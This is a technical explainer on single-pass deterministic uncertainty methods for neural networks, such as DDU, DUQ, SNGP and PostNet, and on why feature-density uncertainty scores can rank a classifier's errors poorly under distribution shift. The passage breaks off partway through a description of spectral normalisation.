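# Why uncertainty estimated from hidden-feature density can be poorly calibrated under distribution shift

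## Estimating uncertainty in one forward pass

A neural network that classifies images returns an answer for every image it receives, including images unlike anything in its training data. Uncertainty estimation adds a second output, a number that is higher when the answer deserves less trust. When the number is high, a system can ignore the prediction or hand the case to a person. Established methods run several networks, or the same network several times, to compute this number. Deterministic uncertainty methods (DUMs) need less computation because they use one network with fixed weights and one forward pass, meaning a single run from input to output. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name. The best-known DUM that uses densities is Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which treats a new image as uncertain if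 few training images lie near it in the network's internal representation.

Postels and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, to test semantic segmentation networks, which assign every pixel in an image to a class such as road, building, pedestrian or sky. They trained the networks on scenes from four simulated towns with the sun directly overhead, then tested them on scenes with the sun lower and lower, down to five degrees below the horizon. In the example they print for the lowest sun, all the networks label practically the whole sky "building". An uncertainty estimate can't correct that mistake, but it should be higher where the network errs more. If it is high over the sky and low over the stretches of road that the network still labels correctly, the rest of the driving system can discount the labels in the sky.

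The ordinary network in that example gave high uncertainty along the edges of objects but low uncertainty across most of the mislabelled sky. The other methods in the picture, two of them deterministic, gave higher uncertainty there. One scene is weak evidence for ranking methods, but it illustrates why a user might want more than the network's class probabilities.

### Shifted inputs and foreign inputs

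The change from midday to dusk is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a network receives in use and the data it was trained on. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of plants, which look very different after rain and after a drought. It distinguishes such shifts from inputs that belong to another task, such as a picture of a bird given to a network trained on cats and dogs.

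An uncertainty score has to do different things for these two kinds of unfamiliar data. Blur, rain and dusk leave the set of classes unchanged. The network will classify some blurred horses correctly and others incorrectly, so a useful score has to rate the wrong answers as more uncertain than the right ones. When an animal classifier is shown photographs of house numbers, every answer it can give is wrong, so the score only has to separate one source of images from another. This is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Postels and colleagues point out that a method can do OOD detection well without taking the classifier into account, but no method can rank a classifier's errors that way. They use "calibration" to mean the ranking of errors, which is looser than its usual meaning of agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy.

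A method that does well at one task may not do well at the other. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested both in *probly*, a software library with an accompanying benchmark, using the same type of network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first test, the classifier could abstain on the images with the highest uncertainty and was scored on its accuracy on the rest. An ordinary single network was highly competitive. In the second test, which measured how well methods detected images from other collections, several methods, including deep ensembles, clearly beat the single network. However, the abstention test used unshifted images, so it doesn't show how well the methods would do in the dusk case.

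### Epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty and softmax entropy

Researchers usually divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge. More data would reduce only the epistemic kind. In a dusk scene, a distant figure that merges with a dark wall may leave too little information in the pixels for any network to decide between "pedestrian" and "building", so the uncertainty is aleatoric. The mislabelled sky is an epistemic problem, because training on dusk images would probably have prevented it.

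The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than these examples suggest. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) describe the numerical split as a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and input features and as epistemic under another.

The simplest uncertainty score comes from the classifier's own output. The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities p(c) that add up to one. Softmax entropy measures how widely the probabilities spread:

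H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), with the sum running over all classes c.

Softmax entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum when all classes are equally probable (about 2.30 for ten classes, with natural logarithms). Calculating it adds almost no computation to a prediction. Postels and colleagues regard it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and expected it to do poorly under distribution shift. That expectation is reasonable, because training fits the probabilities to the training data and nothing in ordinary training forces them to spread out on new kinds of input. They therefore included softmax entropy in their comparison as a simple baseline that a method built for epistemic uncertainty should beat.

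### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

On the usual Bayesian account, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the network's weights. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and where they give different answers for a new input, the training data were not enough to determine the answer. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout and deep ensembles approximate this idea by comparing several predictions for the same input. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's internal units at each training step. MC dropout keeps doing this after training and runs the input through the network perhaps ten times, with different units switched off each time. A deep ensemble runs the input through several networks, commonly five, that were trained from different random initial weights. For both methods, a standard epistemic score is the entropy of the average prediction minus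 the average entropy of the individual predictions. If one network gives all its probability to "cat" and another gives all of it to "dog", each prediction has entropy zero and their average has entropy log 2, so the epistemic score is log 2, or about 0.69. If both networks instead give each label a probability of one half, the score is zero and all of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty. They consider MC dropout worse because its variants all stay close to a single solution and it tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

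Ensembles and MC dropout both require extra computation. An ensemble of five needs five times the computation and memory of one network. MC dropout takes no more computation to train than an ordinary network, but it has to run the network several times for each prediction. On one graphics processor, Postels and colleagues measured 0.36 milliseconds per small image for an ordinary network, 5.17 for MC dropout with ten runs, and 0.49 for DDU. DDU's training took about twice as long per image as ordinary training, but a developer only has to train it once. MC dropout's fourteenfold slowdown can rule it out for a car that has to label every camera frame in real time.

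There was also a theoretical case for using a single network. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and Padhy (2020) argued that a network can give the best possible worst-case uncertainty estimates only if its uncertainty reflects how far an input lies from the training data. They called this property distance awareness, and it does not require more than one network.

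### How deterministic methods differ

Deterministic methods use a network's hidden features, the vector of numbers it computes from an input just before its output layer. In the driving networks described above, this vector had 1,024 entries for each location on a coarse grid over the image. An input's hidden features are its coordinates in feature space, where a DUM measures distance or density.

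A classifier needs only the information that separates its classes, so training may lead it to discard the rest. If it then maps unfamiliar inputs to the same hidden features as training inputs, which is called feature collapse, no score based on those features alone can tell the two apart.

Postels and colleagues sort the methods by two design choices. One is how a method regularises the features, meaning the constraint it adds in training to prevent feature collapse. Methods based on distance awareness tie distances between hidden features to distances between inputs by limiting how much the network may stretch or shrink them (a bi-Lipschitz constraint). They need a measure of distance between inputs, which is hard to choose for images. Methods based on informative representations don't need such a measure. They make the network retain more about each input than its task requires. For example,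 MIR adds a second module in training that has to reconstruct the input image from the features. DCU first trains the network to tell individual images apart, and invertible networks use layers that cannot lose information.

The other choice is how to compute uncertainty from the features. Some methods take it from the prediction. Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) keeps one reference point per class and uses the distance to the nearest one as its uncertainty. Liu and colleagues' spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain away from the training points. DUE is closely related to SNGP. The remaining methods fit a density model to the training features and score a new input by the likelihood of its features, called its feature density. Low density means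 high uncertainty. DDU, MIR and DCU fit one Gaussian distribution per class after training, while PostNet learns its densities together with the classifier.

| How the method regularises features | Uncertainty from the prediction | Uncertainty from a density model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance awareness | DUQ, SNGP, DUE | DDU |
| Informative representations | none | MIR, DCU, PostNet, invertible networks |

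The cell is empty because output layers like SNGP's assume that distances between features reflect distances between inputs, and representations can be informative without preserving those distances.

### The argument for density scores

Density scores have practical attractions. A developer can fit the density model after training, and the score doesn't depend on what kind of output the network produces. Postels and colleagues list DDU and MIR as free of restrictions on the task, whereas they list DUQ and SNGP as limited to classification. The reason to expect that such a score will also flag a network's mistakes under distribution shift comes down to three premises:

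1. A shifted input has hidden features that lie away from those of the training data.
2. The density model assigns a lower likelihood to the features there.
3. The lower the likelihood, the more probable it is that the network's prediction is wrong.

In the driving case, the argument would be that as the sun sinks, the features of sky pixels drift away from those of midday skies, so the Gaussians that DDU fitted to midday features assign them less and less likelihood. The network also has to apply its rule for telling sky from building in a region where it had few or no examples, so its errors should become more frequent as the likelihood falls.

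Each step depends on a different part of the method. The features can move only if the network has avoided feature collapse, which the regularisation is meant to prevent. The likelihood can fall in the right places only if a handful of Gaussians describes the training features well enough. The step from low likelihood to error is an assumption about the classifier, which Postels and colleagues express as locations in feature space carrying information about whether predictions are correct. This assumption is common in the literature. For example, *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) describes distance scores as able to identify both foreign inputs and regions within the training distribution where a model fails to generalise.

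OOD detection requires only that the features move and their likelihood drops. If a network that classifies animals is given an image of a house number, its prediction is wrong wherever the features land. But in an image taken at dusk, a network still labels many pixels correctly, so the uncertainty score is useful only if it is higher for the pixels it labels incorrectly.

### How researchers regard these methods in 2026

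Single-pass methods have a good reputation. Gillis and Trappenberg grade families of uncertainty methods as low, medium or high, where high means comparable to deep ensembles and medium means clearly better than an ordinary network's top class probability. They grade DUQ, DDU and DUE together in one row, as high for OOD detection and medium to high for calibration. MC dropout gets medium for both. They cite the paper in which Mukhoti and colleagues introduced DDU as the source for the row, and they caution that grades based on the paper that introduced a method need an independent comparison. The row also combines one density method with two that take uncertainty from the prediction, so its grades are weak evidence about feature density alone.

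DDU also remains in use. Hofman and colleagues include it in their library alongside DUQ. *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026), a study of which particle orbits in an accelerator stay stable, uses DDU as a comparison method. DDU did slightly better than the study's own variant of SNGP on the full test set, but on three individual accelerator configurations its uncertainty was unreliable or higher where it was expected to be low. Each method was trained only once, so chance could account for some of these results.

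Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the reliability of deterministic estimates is sensitive to architecture and training choices, citing a finding by Postels and colleagues. But Postels and colleagues go much further, concluding that poor calibration under distribution shift is an inherent problem of such estimates. They advise against relying purely on distances or likelihoods in feature space when a user needs well-calibrated uncertainty.

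## From hidden features to an uncertainty score

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) introduced DDU in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* to test whether single-pass methods need special output layers. They took the kind of regularised network that SNGP uses, kept an ordinary softmax layer, and fitted a simple density model to the hidden features after training. This combination detected out-of-distribution images better than DUQ and SNGP did, so they concluded that the more complex output layers were unnecessary.

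### How DDU works

DDU starts with a residual network, in which each block computes x + g(x), its input plus a learned correction. This makes it harder for a block to discard information about its input. The network trains as usual with cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the correct class gets a low probability. Mukhoti and colleagues add spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. They rely on spectral normalisation and the residual connections to prevent feature collapse.

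DDU also makes two small changes to the network so that its features are more sensitive to the input. Where a standard residual network reduces the resolution, its shortcut connection uses only the top-left value in each two-by-two patch, whereas DDU averages all four. DDU also replaces the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with one that multiplies them by 0.01 so that they can affect later layers.

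After training, the developer runs the training images through the network once more and records their hidden features. If class c has N_c of the N training images, DDU computes the following from their features z_i, with the sums running over the images in that class:

- the mean, μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ z_i
- the covariance matrix, S_c = (1/(N_c − 1)) Σ (z_i − μ_c)(z_i − μ_c)ᵀ
- the share of the training set, π_c = N_c/N

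The mean and covariance define one Gaussian distribution per class, q(z|y = c), and π_c is its weight, q(y = c). Fitting this model requires no further training of the network and no examples of foreign images.

For a new image, the network computes the features z and the softmax probabilities in the same forward pass. DDU then evaluates the density of the features:

q(z) = Σ q(z|y) q(y), with the sum running over all classes y.

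The density q(z) is high if z lies where at least one class had many training images. A low density counts as high epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the softmax probabilities is the measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

The covariance matrices can become large. The main network in DDU's experiments on small images, a Wide-ResNet-28-10, has 640 hidden features, so ten classes need ten matrices of 640 × 640 entries, or about 4 million numbers. A ResNet-50 trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet has 2,048 features, so its matrices contain about 4.2 billion numbers. Mukhoti and colleagues did run DDU on ImageNet, but *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the SNGP paper, describes such mixture models as computationally prohibitive with that many classes.

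A class can also have too few images to determine its covariance matrix. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, has 500 training images per class, fewer than the 640 dimensions of the features. The matrix then has no inverse until the developer adds a small constant to its diagonal, and the density in some directions depends on that constant.

### Gaussian density and Mahalanobis distance

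The logarithm of the density for one class is

log q(z|y = c) = −½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − ½ log det S_c − (d/2) log 2π,

where d is the number of features. The product (z − μ_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c) is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far z is from the class mean relative to the spread of the class in that direction. Suppose that a class has a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 10 along another. A point 5 units from the mean along the narrow axis has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 25, while a point 5 units away along the wide axis has one of only 0.25. The determinant adjusts for the overall size of the class, since a broad Gaussian spreads the same total probability over more space.

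Mahalanobis distance was in use for OOD detection before DDU. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to classifiers that had already finished training, without any regularisation of the features. They gave all classes one shared covariance matrix S and scored an input by its closest class:

M(x) = max over c of −(z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

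With a shared covariance, the remaining terms of the log-density are the same for every class, so ranking inputs by M(x) is the same as ranking them by their density under the best-fitting Gaussian. DDU gives each class its own covariance and adds the class densities instead of taking the maximum. Adding them usually makes little difference, because if two equally common classes have log-densities of −500 and −520, the second contributes about two billionths as much as the first.

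Lee and colleagues had a reason to expect Gaussian features. If each class follows a Gaussian with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives the class probabilities as

p(c|z) ∝ π_c exp(−½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)).

Multiplying out the exponent produces the term −½ zᵀS⁻¹z, which is the same for every class, so it cancels. The remaining terms are linear in z, as in a softmax layer. Other distributions can lead to the same layer, so this doesn't prove that the features of a softmax classifier are Gaussian. In support of the Gaussian assumption, Lee and colleagues found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax layer.

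The derivation also shows that an input can move far from all the training data, lowering its density, without changing its softmax probabilities, because the cancelled term depends on z but is the same for every class. But under this model, that term does not affect which class the network chooses.

Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and used images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as foreign images. They measured OOD detection by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random foreign image as more unusual than a random familiar one (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect). The highest softmax probability reached 89.88%, and the plain Mahalanobis score reached 93.92%.

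Two additions raised this to 99.14%. One slightly changes the pixels of each test image to increase its score, which separates familiar and foreign images more clearly. The other combines Mahalanobis scores from several layers, with weights that a logistic regression learns from validation data. Mukhoti and colleagues left both out of DDU. They criticised Lee and colleagues' method for relying on foreign images for tuning, although Lee and colleagues reported that it could also be tuned without them.

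### Density first, softmax second

Mukhoti and colleagues intend users to check the density first. If q(z) falls below a threshold set from the densities of the training images, the input counts as out-of-distribution and the user should not trust the softmax output. If q(z) is above the threshold, high softmax entropy indicates an ambiguous input and low entropy indicates a clear one.

An experiment with Dirty-MNIST illustrates this. The dataset combines MNIST's handwritten digits with an equal number of ambiguous artificial digits, which have several plausible labels. Pictures of clothing served as images unlike the training data. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but the clothing received entropies across the whole range. Feature density separated the clothing from the digits, but the clear and ambiguous digits had overlapping densities. In two older network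 designs without residual connections or spectral normalisation, however, the densities of clothing and digits also overlapped.

A classifier will get many ambiguous digits wrong, and density does not help identify those errors even when DDU works as intended. DDU therefore does not use density alone to decide which predictions to trust. It does let low density override a confident softmax output, which works only if the model's predictions on low-density foreign or shifted inputs are actually untrustworthy.

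They also gave a theoretical reason not to rely on softmax entropy for epistemic uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble's average prediction has an entropy of 1.0 for each of two images, but the ensemble's epistemic score is 0.6 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The average entropies of the individual networks are then 0.4 and 0.9. At least one network must therefore have lower softmax entropy on the first image, even though the ensemble has higher epistemic uncertainty about it. A developer who trains only one network can't know in advance whether it will behave this way. The argument shows that softmax entropy can rank epistemic uncertainty wrongly, but not that it ranks errors wrongly.

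Mukhoti and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as a quantity that is high for an unseen input and falls when that input is added to the training set. Feature density fits this definition better than softmax entropy does. When they trained networks on larger and larger subsets of Dirty-MNIST, density rose while softmax entropy stayed roughly the same.

In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) had set a stricter requirement. They expected high epistemic uncertainty only for unfamiliar inputs on which the network performs worse, and they criticised earlier work, including the papers that introduced DUQ and SNGP, for equating epistemic uncertainty with OOD detection. If a network reliably recognises a horse in a blurred photograph unlike anything in its training set, its uncertainty should be low under their requirement but high if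 epistemic uncertainty is equated with OOD detection.

### Other methods that use density

The same 2020 paper by Postels and colleagues is the source of MIR. They identified epistemic uncertainty with surprise, −log p(z), and estimated the density with one or more Gaussians per class after reducing the number of feature dimensions. They first did this for networks with ordinary training. They then added MIR's reconstruction module, a decoder D, and trained the network on the combined loss

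L = L_task + λ · MSE(x, D(z)),

where MSE is the mean squared error of the reconstruction. A larger λ makes the network keep more details that its task doesn't require, such as the colour of a background. The reconstruction loss improved OOD detection, but the authors already noted that it made calibration close to the training data ambiguous.

Postels and colleagues also showed that the choice of layer matters. A deterministic network can lose information about its input from one layer to the next but cannot add any, so early layers are sensitive to more kinds of change than late ones. In their experiments, densities from early layers were more likely to mark new data as unlike the training data, while densities from late layers behaved more like the uncertainty of an ensemble. DDU uses the last convolutional layer.

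DCU changes how the network learns its features by using contrastive learning, which trains the network to group two altered versions of the same image and separate them from versions of other images. This rewards the network for keeping details that distinguish one horse from another, which a horse-or-dog classifier could discard. Postels and colleagues use the name DCU for two separate proposals. According to them, one fits Gaussians to each class much as DDU does. The other, Wu and Goodman's *A Simple Framework for Uncertainty in Contrastive Learning* (2020), learns a distribution in feature space and uses its variance as the confidence measure. Mukhoti and colleagues considered contrastive learning a possible alternative to spectral normalisation, but noted that it may need very large datasets.

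*Posterior Network* (2020), or PostNet, models density with normalising flows, which turn a simple distribution into a more complicated one through a series of invertible steps and can represent shapes that a single Gaussian can't. PostNet learns a separate density for each class while the classifier trains. It then converts the densities into pseudo-counts, as if the network had observed a certain number of examples of each class near the input.

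The pseudo-counts determine a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities. With two classes, the parameters (90, 10) and (9, 1) both give an average prediction of 90% for the first class. The first pair represents a hundred observations and the second only ten, so the first leaves much less doubt about the 90%. Far from the training data, the densities and therefore the pseudo-counts approach zero, and the prediction returns to a fixed prior. Low density thus directly reduces PostNet's confidence, whereas DDU leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged and reports the density separately.

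*Natural Posterior Network* (NatPN, 2021) extends this approach beyond class labels to targets that follow other exponential-family distributions, such as a normal distribution for a measurement or a Poisson distribution for a count.

A more flexible density model doesn't guarantee better uncertainty estimates. In the 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, PostNet did consistently worse than an ordinary network when the classifier could abstain on uncertain images, and it was among the worst methods at detecting foreign images. PostNet differs from DDU in its training as well as its density model, so these results don't show that the flows caused the poor performance. *Posterior Network* reports that too many feature dimensions hurt performance and that mixtures of Gaussians were less stable than flows.

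### Methods that build distance into the output layer

In DUQ, SNGP and DUE, the prediction itself depends on distance in feature space.

DUQ comes from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) and has no softmax layer. It multiplies the features f(x) by a learned matrix W_c and compares the result with the reference point of each class, its centroid e_c. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) gives the class score as

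K_c = exp(−(1/n) ‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2σ²)),

where n is a normalising factor and σ controls how quickly the score falls with distance. The score is 1 at the centroid and approaches 0 far away. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score and uses the distance to that centroid as its uncertainty. Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and each centroid follows a moving average of the features of its class.

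DUQ can't tell ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that an image readable as either a 4 or a 9 may lie between the centroids for those two classes and far from both, just like an image of something else entirely.

DUQ has also been difficult to train on larger problems. Mukhoti and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports the same difficulty with CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and attributes it to DUQ's regularisation, a penalty on the gradient with respect to the input. In that paper's experiments, replacing the penalty with spectral normalisation and tuning the settings carefully allowed DUQ to reach an AUROC of 88.7% for detecting SVHN with a network trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 89.6% for DDU. DUQ's results varied much more, with a margin of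 6.3 points compared with 1.6 for DDU.

SNGP approximates its Gaussian process because the cost of an exact one grows with the cube of the number of training points. It passes the hidden features h(x) through D random cosine functions:

φ(x) = √(2σ²/D) · cos(−W h(x) + b).

Here σ² sets the scale of the Gaussian process. The entries of W and b are random and stay fixed. Training learns only the weights β that combine the cosines into class scores, called logits, along with the rest of the network. A second approximation then estimates how precisely the training data determine β. For two classes, the covariance matrix C of these weights follows from

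C⁻¹ = τI + Σ p_i (1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ,

where τ is a constant, I is the identity matrix, and p_i is the predicted probability for training example i. The variance of a new logit is var(x) = φ(x)ᵀ C φ(x), which should be larger for inputs far from the training data. SNGP uses this variance to damp the logits before it computes the class probabilities:

p(y|x) = softmax(logit(x) / √(1 + λ · var(x))), with λ usually set to π/8.

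Suppose two classes have logits of 4 and 0. With no variance, the first class gets a probability of about 98%. A variance of 10 reduces it to 86%, and a variance of 100 reduces it to 65%. Damping never changes the predicted class, but it moves the probabilities closer together as the variance grows.

SNGP's final probabilities therefore reflect both distance from the training data and how close the class scores are, so two inputs at the same distance can have different entropies. DDU gives inputs with the same density the same epistemic score, regardless of what the classifier predicts. Mukhoti and colleagues regard SNGP's mixing as a disadvantage because a user can't tell an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. The mixing could be useful for ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, since either condition can lead to a mistake.

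DUE replaces the random cosines with inducing points, a small set of learned reference points in feature space that stand in for the full training set. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports that ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10 and that DUE ran only 3% slower than a softmax network.

They made the change because SNGP's uncertainty in regions without data shrinks as the training set grows. Every training example adds a term to the formula for C⁻¹, but the number of cosine functions stays fixed. Once the examples cover all D directions, more data make every weight more certain, so the variance falls even in regions with no training data. They demonstrated this on a one-dimensional regression problem with a gap in the data. SNGP was very uncertain in the gap when trained on a thousand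 points, but with a million, its uncertainty there was indistinguishable from its uncertainty near the data. DUE's uncertainty in the gap remained high.

The objection is mathematically sound, but the effect should be slower in classification. The factor p_i(1 − p_i) is only about 0.001 when the network gives a training example a probability of 0.999, so examples the network has learned confidently add little certainty. Liu and colleagues also reported that, in their one-dimensional test, predictions away from the data depended on where the inducing points lay and did not return to the prior as an exact Gaussian process would. They acknowledged that a more modern version might fix this.

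### DDU's original results

Mukhoti and colleagues compared DDU with these methods mainly on OOD detection. The table gives AUROC in per cent for Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs. The OOD images came from SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Uncertainty score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 |
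| DUQ | 93.71 | 85.92 | 86.83 |
| SNGP | 94.00 | 91.13 | 89.97 |
| DDU, feature density | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy of the average | 97.73 | 92.13 | 90.06 |
| Ensemble of five, epistemic score | 97.18 | 91.33 | 90.90 |

DDU had the best result of any single network in all three comparisons and was roughly level with the ensemble of five. Its classification accuracy was almost the same as the softmax network's. The size of DDU's advantage depended on the architecture. With a ResNet-50, its AUROC on SVHN was 94.77%, less than one point above softmax entropy.

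They also tested networks trained on ImageNet against ImageNet-O, a set of difficult images from outside its classes. With a ResNet-50, softmax entropy correctly ranked 50.65% of pairs of familiar and foreign images, no better than guessing. The epistemic score from an ensemble of three reached 55.46%, and DDU reached 59.44%. DDU with a wider network had the best result in the comparison, 63.15%, but still misranked more than a third of the pairs.

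The other main test was active learning, in which a system repeatedly chooses unlabelled examples for a person to label and then retrains on them. Epistemic uncertainty should help it choose examples it can learn from. Each method started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and added five at a time. To reach 90% accuracy, the network that chose by softmax entropy needed 245 labelled images, DDU needed 160, and an ensemble of three networks that used its epistemic score needed 155.

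The gap was larger on Dirty-MNIST, where the pool contained 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Selecting by softmax entropy favours ambiguous digits, from which the network learns little, and the network trained this way never got far beyond 50% accuracy. DDU reached 70% with 240 labelled images and clearly beat SNGP and DUQ. But this pool was an extreme case that suits a score designed to ignore ambiguity. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, which used CIFAR-10 and tabular datasets, choosing examples by total uncertainty worked at least as well as choosing them by epistemic uncertainty alone.

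One experiment did use shifted images, from CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with blur, noise and other corruptions at increasing intensities. Mukhoti and colleagues plotted AUROC against corruption intensity, and DDU did better than softmax entropy and SNGP. But these curves measure how well a score separates corrupted images from clean ones, not how well it separates wrong predictions from right ones.

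AUROC for this task compares only pairs of one clean and one corrupted image. Assigning higher uncertainty to a slightly blurred image of a horse than to a clean one counts as a success, even when the network classifies both correctly. An uncertainty score could reach 100% AUROC by ranking every corrupted image above every clean one, even if it ordered the corrupted images at random.

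## Distance-aware regularisation and what it guarantees

The argument for density scores starts from the premise that a shifted input has hidden features away from those of the training data. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, so DDU, SNGP and DUE constrain the network while it trains. The property they aim for is the bi-Lipschitz constraint, which Mukhoti and colleagues write as

K_L · d_I(x₁, x₂) ≤ d_F(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d_I(x₁, x₂).

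Here f(x) is the hidden features of an input x, d_I measures distance between inputs, and d_F measures distance between features. The same positive constants K_L and K_U have to work for every pair of inputs.

The left side rules out feature collapse. If K_L is 0.1 and a dusk image lies at least 20 units from every training image, its features must lie at least 2 units from those of every training image. The right side limits how sharply the features can change. Without it, a little sensor noise could move a familiar image's features a long way, and the classifier would generalise poorly.

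The constraint concerns distances between pairs of points, but DDU uses the density of a Gaussian, which can be high even far from every training point. Suppose a class has 640 features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Its training points then lie about √640, or 25, units from the class mean. A new image whose features were exactly at the mean would be about 25 units from every training point, yet it would get the highest density. So DDU could assign a high density to an unfamiliar image even if the network satisfied the constraint perfectly.

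### Why training causes feature collapse

Van Amersfoort and colleagues use two classes of points in a plane to illustrate the problem. An unconstrained network squashed the plane almost into a line, which moved a point from an empty region onto one of the classes. A residual network with spectral normalisation roughly preserved the points' relative positions.

Their explanation applies to deep kernel learning, the family of methods to which DUE belongs. A network computes features, and a Gaussian process makes predictions from the similarities between them. Let K be the matrix of similarities between all N training points, where 1 means identical features and 0 means features far apart. The training objective has a term for how well the model fits the data and a complexity penalty,

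log |K + σ²I|,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the bars denote the determinant. Van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that the fit term approaches a constant, −N/2, as training converges. After that, the network can improve the objective only by making the determinant smaller.

Two training points are enough to show the effect of this penalty. If their similarity is k, the determinant without noise is 1 − k². It falls from 0.99 when k is 0.1 to about 0.02 when k is 0.99, so the network lowers the penalty by moving the two points' features closer together. Because the determinant involves only training points, this directly explains only why the network discards differences between them. Unfamiliar inputs that differ from the training data in the same respects can then get the same features as the training data.

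This argument doesn't cover DDU, which trains with cross-entropy, a loss that contains no determinant. Liu and colleagues give a less formal explanation that does apply to DDU. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the scores for the correct classes grow, so training stretches feature space along the few directions that separate the classes. The network becomes very sensitive to changes in those directions and insensitive to other changes, including those that would reveal an image unlike the training data.

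Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested two deep-kernel methods, SV-DKL and GPDNN, with and without the constraint. SV-DKL's AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN was 0.498 without the constraint, no better than chance, and 0.959 with it. But the architecture also differed, as the unconstrained networks were VGG-19s, an older design without residual connections, and the constrained ones were Wide-ResNets with spectral normalisation. The table compares these results with others in which only spectral normalisation changed. Its figures are AUROC in per cent for detecting SVHN with a network trained on CIFAR-10.

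| Method | Source | Without the constraint | With it | Same architecture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | van Amersfoort and colleagues | 49.8 | 95.9 | no |
| GPDNN | van Amersfoort and colleagues | 87.6 | 95.8 | no |
| Feature density, Wide-ResNet | Mukhoti and colleagues | 96.08 | 97.86 | yes |
| Feature density, VGG-16 | Mukhoti and colleagues | 89.25 | 89.62 | yes |
| SNGP | Liu and colleagues | 96.4 | 96.0 | yes |

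Spectral normalisation changed the AUROC by less than two points when the architecture stayed the same. Switching from VGG-16 to a Wide-ResNet without spectral normalisation raised it by almost seven points. The architecture therefore probably accounts for much of SV-DKL's improvement.

The benefit was larger in some other tests. For Wide-ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, spectral normalisation raised DDU's AUROC for detecting Tiny-ImageNet from 78.13% to 83.13%, but made no difference for SVHN. It also raised SNGP's AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969 when Liu and colleagues used a language model to recognise requests outside a chatbot's range. All of these tests measure OOD detection, so they don't show whether spectral normalisation helps a score to rank a classifier's errors.

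### Gradient penalties and spectral normalisation

DUQ uses a two-sided gradient penalty. For each training input, it adds a term to the loss of the form

λ · (‖∇ₓ r(x)‖ − t)²,

where r(x) is a single number computed from the network's output, ∇ₓ r(x) is its gradient with respect to the input, t is a fixed target such as 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A gradient below the target means that the network responds too little to its input, and one above it means that the network responds too much.

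The gradient penalty encourages sensitivity but doesn't guarantee it. The penalty is soft, and it applies only at the inputs where training evaluates it. Even where the gradient has the right length, r(x) changes at that rate only along the gradient. A small colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so a tiny step in any of the 3,071 independent directions perpendicular to the gradient leaves r(x) almost unchanged. The penalty is also slow to compute because training has to differentiate the gradient. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report that its stability depends on the choice of λ.

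Spectral normalisation acts on the weights instead. A layer with weight matrix W can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most the largest singular value of W. At each training step, the method computes an estimate ŝ of that value and applies the rule

W ← c · W/ŝ if ŝ > c, and otherwise leaves W unchanged,

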